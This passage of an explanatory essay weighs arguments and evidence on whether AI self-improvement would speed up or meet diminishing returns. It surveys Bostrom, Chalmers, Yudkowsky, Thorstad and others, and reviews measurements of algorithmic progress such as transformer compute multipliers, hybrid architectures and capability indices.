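The claim about added intelligence also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't. A system whose ability rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 gains more at each step, but on a scale that counts powers of ten it gains exactly 1 each time. Anyone who says that gains in intelligence shrink should therefore name the scale and explain why that scale matters.

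### Effort and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of progress with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

Effort here means design work, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve a system's intelligence further. If one unit of intelligence takes 2 researcher-years and 20 researchers work on the system, it gains 10 units a year. Recalcitrance rises when improvements get harder to find or when each one adds less intelligence. It doesn't depend on what the system achieves with the added intelligence.

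Rising recalcitrance doesn't have to slow progress, because effort can rise too. Suppose a system does all its own design work, so its effort is proportional to its intelligence I. If recalcitrance is constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is also proportional to I, the two cancel out and the system gains the same amount every year. If recalcitrance is proportional to I², the yearly gain shrinks in proportion to 1/I, but intelligence still grows without limit.

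Nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. Researchers can only infer it from the effort and the rate of improvement, so the equation can't predict anything unless they have another reason to expect recalcitrance to be high or low. Bostrom suggested, for instance, that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet or running on much more hardware. Language models have made this less likely, since their developers already used huge amounts of text and hardware to get them to their present level.

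### When shrinking gains reach a ceiling

Suppose the first improvement adds 10 units of intelligence, and each later one adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total can never exceed 10/(1 − r).

| Each gain compared with the last | First four gains | Total after ten gains | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | just under 20 | 20 |
| Nine tenths as large | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 | 65 | 100 |
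| Equal | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | None |
| A tenth larger | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 | 159 | None |

The total improvement depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is nine tenths of the one before, all the gains after the first add up to nine times the first.

Gains can even shrink forever without their total reaching a ceiling. If the nth improvement adds 10/n units, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. The total is about 52 after 100 improvements and 75 after 1,000, and with enough improvements it passes any number.

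The series also leaves out time. A system that can never pass 20 units might reach 19 within a week or take a century, depending on how quickly it finds improvements.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

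If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail is a 10% gain followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then end up only about 21% above where it started. If each percentage gain were instead 90% of the one before, it would end up at about 2.7 times the starting level.

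Any of the three kinds of shrinking gain could make the thesis fail. The next improvement might be so much harder to find that a better designer can't keep up, or it might add less intelligence than the last one did. Or the extra intelligence might be of little use for designing machines.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the problem with a nuclear reactor, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. The average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce is called k. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down. If k had been slightly below 1, the number of neutrons would have levelled off.

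For an AI system, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement it gets from reinvesting one unit of improvement. Fermi could calculate in advance when k would pass 1 in his reactor because he understood neutrons and uranium. Nobody understands the design of minds nearly as well, and informal arguments about diminishing returns are rarely precise enough to distinguish a k of 0.99 from a k of 1.01.

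Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he still finds the proportionality thesis plausible. If anything, he expects a 10% increase in intelligence to lead to a further increase of more than 10%. He points out that Alan Turing's brain differed only a little from an average one, yet he helped to invent the computer, while most people design nothing comparable.

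This example is weaker than it looks. Turing's ability clearly mattered, but so did the decades of work in mathematical logic that he built on. Alonzo Church independently reached one of Turing's main results in the same year. Turing also didn't design a mind more intelligent than his own, which is what the thesis is about.

### Are improvements getting harder to find?

The best-documented argument for shrinking gains comes from the history of research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for explosive growth rests on poorly supported assumptions. One of his reasons is that researchers find the easy ideas first. His example is Moore's law, the observation that computer chip capacity doubles about every two years. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, one leading estimate is that the productivity of the research behind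 Moore's law fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

That estimate comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* mentions other signs of a slowdown, such as falling approvals of blockbuster drugs, but notes that some people dispute that there is one. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that science has absorbed exponentially growing resources but made only roughly steady progress.

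This evidence supports the claim that improvements get harder to find, but not that progress has to slow down. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years and became roughly 3 million times as capable. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold, but effort rose with it, so the rate of improvement did not fall.

An eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 21.5 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. The people who design chips didn't become more intelligent as chips improved, but AI systems that do design work might. If each doubling let them do over 14% more research in the same time, the next doubling would arrive sooner than the last. If it let them do only 10% more, each doubling would take about 4% longer than the one before, and the fiftieth would take about seven times as long as the first.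 This illustrates Thorstad's point, reported in *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, that small declines in productivity compound, though small gains in the designers' ability compound as well.

This calculation treats research as the only input, although new chips also require factories and experiments. It also measures progress in chips rather than architectures, so direct measurements of how much AI systems have gained from better algorithms would be better evidence. Thorstad's argument would look much weaker if those gains had kept up without much growth in research effort.

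*Rebooting the singularity* replies to critics such as Thorstad, but it defends a weaker hypothesis than the one he attacks. Thorstad disputes that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The paper's hypothesis is that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Progress could speed up a lot and then slow down, in which case both positions would be right.

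### The fizzle argument and the fossil record

Yudkowsky sets out a more theoretical argument for shrinking gains, which he doesn't endorse. For most interesting problems in computer science, improving performance by a constant amount takes exponentially more computation. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself would therefore gain only log(w). If w is a million, the gain is 13.8 units. Reinvesting that gain raises w to 1,000,013.8, which adds only another 0.00001. On these assumptions, a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and an intelligence explosion would stall immediately.

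The result depends on treating one unit of performance as one unit of work. Suppose instead that performance is the number of digits in w, and that each extra unit of performance makes the system ten times as productive. Multiplying w by ten then adds one unit of performance, which multiplies w by ten again, so the gains never shrink. The argument therefore requires evidence of how much each gain improves a designer, as well as evidence that problems are hard.

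Yudkowsky replies with evidence from human evolution. If each step in intelligence required exponentially more work, we would expect evolution to have taken much longer on later steps. But he says it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the usual fossil dates (roughly 4 million years ago for early *Australopithecus*, 2 million for *Homo erectus* and 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*), both intervals lasted around 2 million years.

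This counts against a steep rise in difficulty, but it is rough evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". Selection for intelligence may have been stronger in the second interval, so equal times don't necessarily mean the steps were equally hard. And if evolution usually stalls, only the rare lineage that didn't stall would be around to study its own history. Steady gains in intelligence across several unrelated lineages would be more informative.

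### Content against architecture

The economist Robin Hanson, whose late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion is collected in a book, gave a different reason to expect little from better architectures. He expected future superintelligences to get most of their ability from computing resources and "vast mental content", meaning everything they know and have learned to do. He thought general innovations in architecture would add little by comparison.

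Chollet agreed in part. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, a single brain can't do much without them, so improving one mind in isolation wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, uses evidence from neuroscience to compare two theories of the brain. According to the first, evolution supplied many specialised modules, such as one for recognising faces. According to the second, it supplied a general learning system, some reward machinery and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns almost everything else. Cannell favours the second and estimates that an adult mind is 99.999% a product of culture.

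His best evidence is an experiment published in 2000, in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That part developed the features of visual cortex and let the animals see, though less well than normal. Similarly, some blind people who find their way by listening for echoes use brain areas that normally handle sight.

One commenter objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can permanently remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replied that both theories predict such losses, since damaging a computer also damages the software stored on it. The commenter also noted that people learn from far less data than artificial networks, which suggests that evolution supplied more than a general learner. Cannell's evidence against specialised circuits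 in the cortex is good, but it doesn't address the point about data.

Language models have matched Hanson's and Cannell's expectations fairly closely. Much of their progress has come from more text and more computation, and similar architectures can handle text, images and sound. But a universal learner can still be inefficient. Cannell himself says quantitative differences matter in practice, and an architecture that learned the same things from a tenth of the data would have a huge advantage.

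The argument from content supports the claim that better architectures add little intelligence, but it doesn't show that each one adds less than the last, since the gains could be small and steady. A good test would be to train systems with different architectures on the same data, using the same amount of computation. If the newer architectures did far better, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's view.

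### The chimpanzee comparison

The best-known reply is that people can do far more than chimpanzees, although their brains are only about four times as large. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reports that Yudkowsky concluded from this in 2013 that a steady gain in intelligence doesn't always require exponentially more hardware, and that evolution must have improved the brain's algorithms too. Brain size can respond quickly to natural selection, so if size were all that mattered, the path from chimpanzees to people would probably have been much shorter.

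Accumulated knowledge complicates both conclusions. A person alone in a forest, with no language and nothing learned from others, would not build rockets. Much of the gap between the two species comes from thousands of years of passing on knowledge. Yudkowsky recognises this problem in his outline in *New report*, where he asks how much of the gap comes from people being individually smarter and how much from a gain that could happen only once. Learning to accumulate knowledge through language could be such a gain, and language models already have access to that knowledge.

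But content is only useful to a mind that can absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs, but nothing close to a full language. A fairly small difference in the brain gave people access to an enormous amount of content that chimpanzees can't use, which counts against the broadest form of Hanson's view.

The comparison is strongest as evidence against the claim that added intelligence achieves less and less in the world, because a modest change in the brain eventually transformed the planet. It is weaker evidence about whether improvements keep adding as much intelligence, because it covers only one such change. A brain four times larger than a human one, with equally improved algorithms, might bring another leap in intelligence or very little gain.

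The reply would be weaker if researchers found that human and chimpanzee infants differ mainly in how readily they copy others, because the leap would then look more like a single gain from culture. It would also be weaker if they found that the human brain's algorithms required far more evolutionary change than its size suggests.

### Does extra intelligence keep paying off?

Chollet also doubted that very high intelligence makes much difference to what people achieve. He observed that most people with exceptional IQs lead unremarkable lives, and that some of the most important scientists reported high but not extraordinary scores.

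Sotala cites evidence against shrinking gains. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people over about 50 years. Among people in the top 1% for ability, those in the highest quarter went on to achieve more than those in the lowest quarter.

| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
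| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

These figures allow a rough test of whether gains shrink. If ability follows a bell curve, the highest quarter is about 0.65 standard deviations above the lowest quarter, and the top 1 in 10,000 are another 0.87 above the highest quarter. The share with a patent doubles about every 0.65 standard deviations in both intervals, so proportional gains show no sign of shrinking in this range.

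Chollet is right that most very able people don't do anything spectacular, since even in the most able group 81% had no patent. But ability could still matter at that level. A more serious problem is that able students also get into better universities, which may account for part of the difference. A comparison of people with similar education and opportunities would be more convincing, and if the differences disappeared, Sotala's argument would be much weaker.

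The evidence also covers only the human range. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point, but sees no reason for them to begin exactly where human intelligence ends. Human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal, the energy they use and the space their wiring takes up, and none of these limits depends on whether more intelligence would be useful. He also concedes that returns may have been shrinking all along, but slowly enough that larger brains kept evolving.

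Chalmers adds that one ability might improve without others. A system could keep getting better at programming, for example, without getting better at science or at making peace. But it might still be able to build other systems with those abilities, so a weak link between programming and science in one system wouldn't prevent rapid progress in both. Whether it could build such a system depends on the ability, since a chess program is much easier to test than a program meant to make peace.

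### Limits to prediction

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2016 that the world limits how useful intelligence can be. In a passage Sotala quotes, he points out that uncertainty grows the further ahead we forecast. Any manageable model simplifies the world, and making it more accurate requires exponentially more computation. Beyond some horizon, forecasts become useless however intelligent the forecaster is.

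Weather forecasting shows how large improvements can bring small gains. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in the initial measurements would make the forecast useful for only two more days, and making the measurements 1,000 times as accurate would add only about 20 days. This supports the claim that added intelligence achieves less in the world, but it doesn't show whether architectures can keep improving.

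Sotala replies with more results from the forecasting tournament in which teams beat individuals. Participants answered questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU. The best performers, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. In the first year, the superforecasters' error score was 0.25, about what a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 65%. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57%, and guessing would score 0.5. The superforecasters' score improved to 0.07 in the second year, equivalent to 81%, though the questions may also have been easier.

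The superforecasters also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Most of the superforecasters were not experts on the questions, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on them, so their advantage seems to have come mainly from using information better. This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters, and even professionals, are well short of the limit of forecasting accuracy.

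But it doesn't show that there is no limit, or that any limit is far above the superforecasters. Sotala also quotes Kahneman and Klein on an earlier study, in which experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They suggest that such events may be impossible to forecast, and ask who could have predicted the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Lawrence's argument would be stronger if the best people and AI systems ended up with about the same scores however much computation they used, and weaker if more capable systems kept forecasting further ahead without better data.

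An intelligent system also doesn't need to predict everything in advance. Chess experts can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, but they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. Sotala adds that the consequences of a rare event, such as a terrorist attack, may be much easier to predict than the event itself. The limits of prediction can also change, as they did for weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology. Limits to prediction therefore reduce the value of extra intelligence more for fixed long-range plans than for tasks that allow frequent corrections.

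### What a larger brain could do

Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram programming language, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of computation. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he argues that much of the world is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what a system will do is to follow it step by step. Brains cope by finding exceptions, or "pockets of reducibility", where a shortcut gives the answer, such as a law of physics that predicts where a ball will land.

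Wolfram expects a larger brain to hold more of these shortcuts in mind at once. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, while a larger mind might use millions of concepts. It might also follow more deeply nested sentences, notice analogies between distant fields and control more moving parts. People could fly helicopters by hand, for example, but couldn't fly quadcopters until computers took over most of the work. But even a larger brain couldn't predict an irreducible process without going through its steps.

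His theory gives only partial support to the claim that each addition to intelligence achieves less than the last. On some problems, a larger brain would have no advantage except speed. But he thinks there are infinitely many shortcuts to find, so a larger brain would always have more to discover, though he can't say how many of them would be useful. The theory would count more strongly against large gains if bigger AI systems kept learning new concepts that didn't help them predict or control anything.

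Most of what Wolfram describes comes from size, and he suspects that the details of a brain's architecture matter little to its core abilities. He makes an exception for minds that follow several branching and merging lines of thought at once. He thinks adding neurons to a human brain would never produce such a mind, which would need a different architecture.

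## Measuring what better architectures have added

Researchers rarely compare large architectures on equal data and computation, because training a large model twice is very expensive. Most published figures for "algorithmic progress" come instead from comparing existing models, which also differ in size, data and training.

### Separating architecture from everything else

The comparison can be simple for ordinary software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) describes an experiment on programs that solve logic problems. The experimenters ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

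A language model's performance depends on its architecture, size, training data and training method, and on how long it reasons before answering. A fair test of architecture has to control for the other four, but each design also works best with its own training settings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the example of SGD, a simple rule for adjusting weights. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse for transformers than another rule, Adam, until a study found settings that made the difference very small.

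Researchers usually express the gain from a better method as a compute multiplier, the factor by which the method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 10^20 operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10^19, the multiplier is 5.

Better data can have a multiplier, as can anything else that saves computation. Ho and Besiroglu's paper estimated algorithmic progress from evaluations of over 200 language models. It attributes to algorithms any improvement over time that model size and the amount of data can't explain, so choosing better data counts as a better algorithm. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls the label "algorithmic progress" misleading for this reason.

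Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of newer data and newer model recipes. They combined public recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. The 3.7 isn't all due to architecture, since a recipe also includes settings such as the learning rate.

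The two multipliers also overlap. Their product is 44, but changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Patel and Han add that model research may have contributed most by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

Reasoning models make the gains harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from ordinary to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in computation during pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. But a reasoning model uses more computation on every question, so part of the computation saved in training is used later instead.

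### What a multiplier is worth

Pre-training reduces a model's prediction error. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some of the error is irreducible, because most texts could continue in several reasonable ways. The rest roughly follows a power law:

reducible error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the error falls. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. An architecture with a compute multiplier of 10 achieves the same reduction without the extra computation. A second tenfold multiplier removes about 11% of the remaining reducible error.

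| Combined multiplier | Reducible error left | Removed by the latest tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 8.6 points |

Halving the reducible error takes a combined multiplier of 2^20, or about a million. Each improvement therefore removes less error than the last, even if researchers keep finding equally good ones. But a smaller reduction in error doesn't have to mean a smaller gain in ability, since slightly higher accuracy on each step can make much longer tasks possible.

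### The move to transformers

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and store what they retain in a fixed-size memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters on the same dataset. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so ten times as much computation removed 14% of an LSTM's reducible error and 19% of a transformer's.

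The multiplier grows with scale because the exponents differ. To match an LSTM trained with computation C, a transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The multiplier is therefore proportional to C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 at a reducible error of 3.4 to 29 at an error of 2.5. Extrapolating the curves gives a multiplier of about 77 at the amounts of computation common in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352 at 2023 levels.

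Gundlach and colleagues then estimated a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of this on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for dividing up gains that multiply. Another 16% comes from a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data, a training method rather than an architecture.

Later changes to the transformer added much less. A version with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Most of the individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and their gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, but the measured figure was 7.9.

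Measured progress can therefore continue for years without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. The transformers' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if computation had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of that gain would still have come from the transformer.

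The large multipliers are much less certain than the small ones. The paper estimates the total multiplier at 10^22 operations, but the experiments used far less computation. Even with the curves fixed to a measured point, changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train transformers at scale, and equal effort might have improved the LSTMs.

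### Why the yearly estimates disagree

Ho and Besiroglu's paper found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Later estimates of this yearly factor are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), gives about 6. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at MIRI, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gives between 16 and 60.

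| Source | What it covers | Yearly factor | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at a small scale | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, measured by prediction error | about 3 | halving every 5–14 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, measured by benchmarks | about 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | about 10 | 2–50 |
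| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models' scores | 16–60 | 2–200 |

Part of the difference arises because matching a score can take less computation than reaching it first. The MIRI researcher tracked the least computation needed to match an existing score and measured how quickly it fell. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance for about 3% of that model's training computation. The first developer to reach a score can't save computation this way, because the stronger model doesn't exist yet.

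The MIRI figures also include later phases of training, such as teaching a model to reason. A critic commenting on the forum version of the post noted that reasoning models use more computation when they answer, and that newer models are more likely to have been trained with benchmarks in mind. Both would make progress look faster than it was.

The method is also noisy. It fits a separate line for each level of performance, and the resulting yearly factors ranged from 2 to about 30,000, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. When the researcher left out two models that the critic considered inefficient, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed the same, which is a reason to prefer the median.

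The factor of 6 depends heavily on how much of the improvement is attributed to extra computation. To estimate this, Ho and Denain compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two generations implied yearly factors of 5 and 4, but the third implied 20.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that algorithmic gains in computer vision also look bigger when the target is harder, because an old method might need an enormous amount of computation to reach it. The growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs has the same effect.

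None of these figures measures architecture alone. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a model from almost six years earlier, although the two models' designs are not very different. Better data and larger scale probably explain much of the gap.

### Newer designs at equal computation

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made one of the cleanest large comparisons. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with recurrent layers, and kept the data and most of the settings the same. Like an LSTM, these newer recurrent layers update a fixed-size memory with each token, but they can process many tokens in parallel during training.

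The hybrid reached the same prediction error with 35% less computation, a multiplier of 1/0.65 = 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with 49% less, a multiplier of 2.0. After pre-training, the hybrid was better than Olmo 3 at mathematics but slightly worse at code, scoring 17.1 against 19.6. It moved ahead on the main code tests after a further phase of training, though that phase used somewhat different data and settings.

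The new layers also ease the limit on immediate answers, since they can in theory keep track of the swapped cups as they read, without writing out steps. They also use less memory, since each stores about 1 megabyte regardless of the text's length, while a full attention layer can store about 500 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. A multiplier for training computation doesn't include this saving.

Other comparisons find gains of a similar size. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) tested three new ways of passing results between layers, and their multipliers over a plain transformer averaged 1.58, 1.35 and 1.30 across four model sizes. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also found that hybrids beat pure attention at equal computation, and that designs with seven simpler layers for every attention layer did well when a lot of computation was available. The teams in all of these studies tested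 designs they had chosen to develop, so their results probably favour the new designs somewhat.

An earlier change, the mixture of experts, gained more by using only some of a model's weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a multiplier of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimated 7 at 10^22 operations and another that estimated 20 at 10^20.

The multipliers so far are an extrapolated 352 for the transformer, perhaps 2 to 20 for mixtures of experts, and 1.5 to 2 for the hybrid. The gains appear to be shrinking, and the hybrid's small multiplier isn't due to a small test, since its training took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. But these are only three changes, measured in different ways against different baselines. If big improvements are rare, we would also expect a run of small ones between them. The hybrid's advantage may also grow, because Merrill and colleagues found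 that it scales better than the transformer.

### What a capabilities index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses the method from Ho and Denain's paper, which predicts a model's result on a benchmark as

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(M − D)))

where M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply results rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%.

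Adding 10 to every M and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every M and D and halving every a. Epoch therefore has to choose a scale, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20-point gap is a convention, and every yearly gain would be twice as large if Epoch had chosen a gap of 40.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best score rose by about 0.55 a year. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 0.39. Better algorithms and data added about 0.30 a year. That leaves 0.25 a year for extra computation, which implies that computation grew about 4.5-fold a year. The steady gains therefore depended on exponentially growing computation, and each further point required more additional operations than the last.

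The same data show accelerating progress when measured by time horizon instead of the index. Ho and Denain estimate a model's time horizon in minutes as e^(3.69M − 4.58), where M is its score on the index. A gain of 0.55 on the index therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, and linear gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks. Ten times the computation makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long. Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on how much more valuable a long task is than a short one, which the index doesn't measure.

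The index is evidence that progress had not levelled off by late 2025. The estimated yearly gain roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69, a few months before the first reasoning models. The estimation method often produced accelerations from simulated data that had none, so the date and size of the change are uncertain. Reasoning models gained from a new training method and longer reasoning, so even a real acceleration would be weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

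A single score can also hide uneven progress. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, but worse on one that involved images.

### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

If AI systems speed up AI research, past gains could be a poor guide to future ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this speedup as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

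Suppose that 1% more capable AI increases research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 1.2% more capable. The product of 0.5 and 1.2 is 0.6, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and eventually 2.5% in total. This product plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, so if it were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI systems might improve at benchmarks for AI research without improving at broader, economically valuable tasks. The two rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote fit this pattern, as does the gap Naam sees between benchmark trends and OpenAI's own research work.

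AI may speed up some kinds of improvement more than others. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could find better training data simply by testing many options. Architectures may be harder to improve this way if their advantages appear only at large scale, because every test would then need a lot of computation. Small tests can also mislead, as in a study cited by Forethought in which filtering the data helped small training runs but hurt large ones.

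Forethought thinks dependence on scale could also make an intelligence explosion more likely, because larger training runs might reveal improvements that were previously undetectable. Epoch AI likewise considers the overall effect unclear. One test would be to have AI systems search for architectures using only small experiments, then train the best ones at a much larger scale. If their advantages held up or grew, the cost of computation would be less of an obstacle to AI improving its own design.
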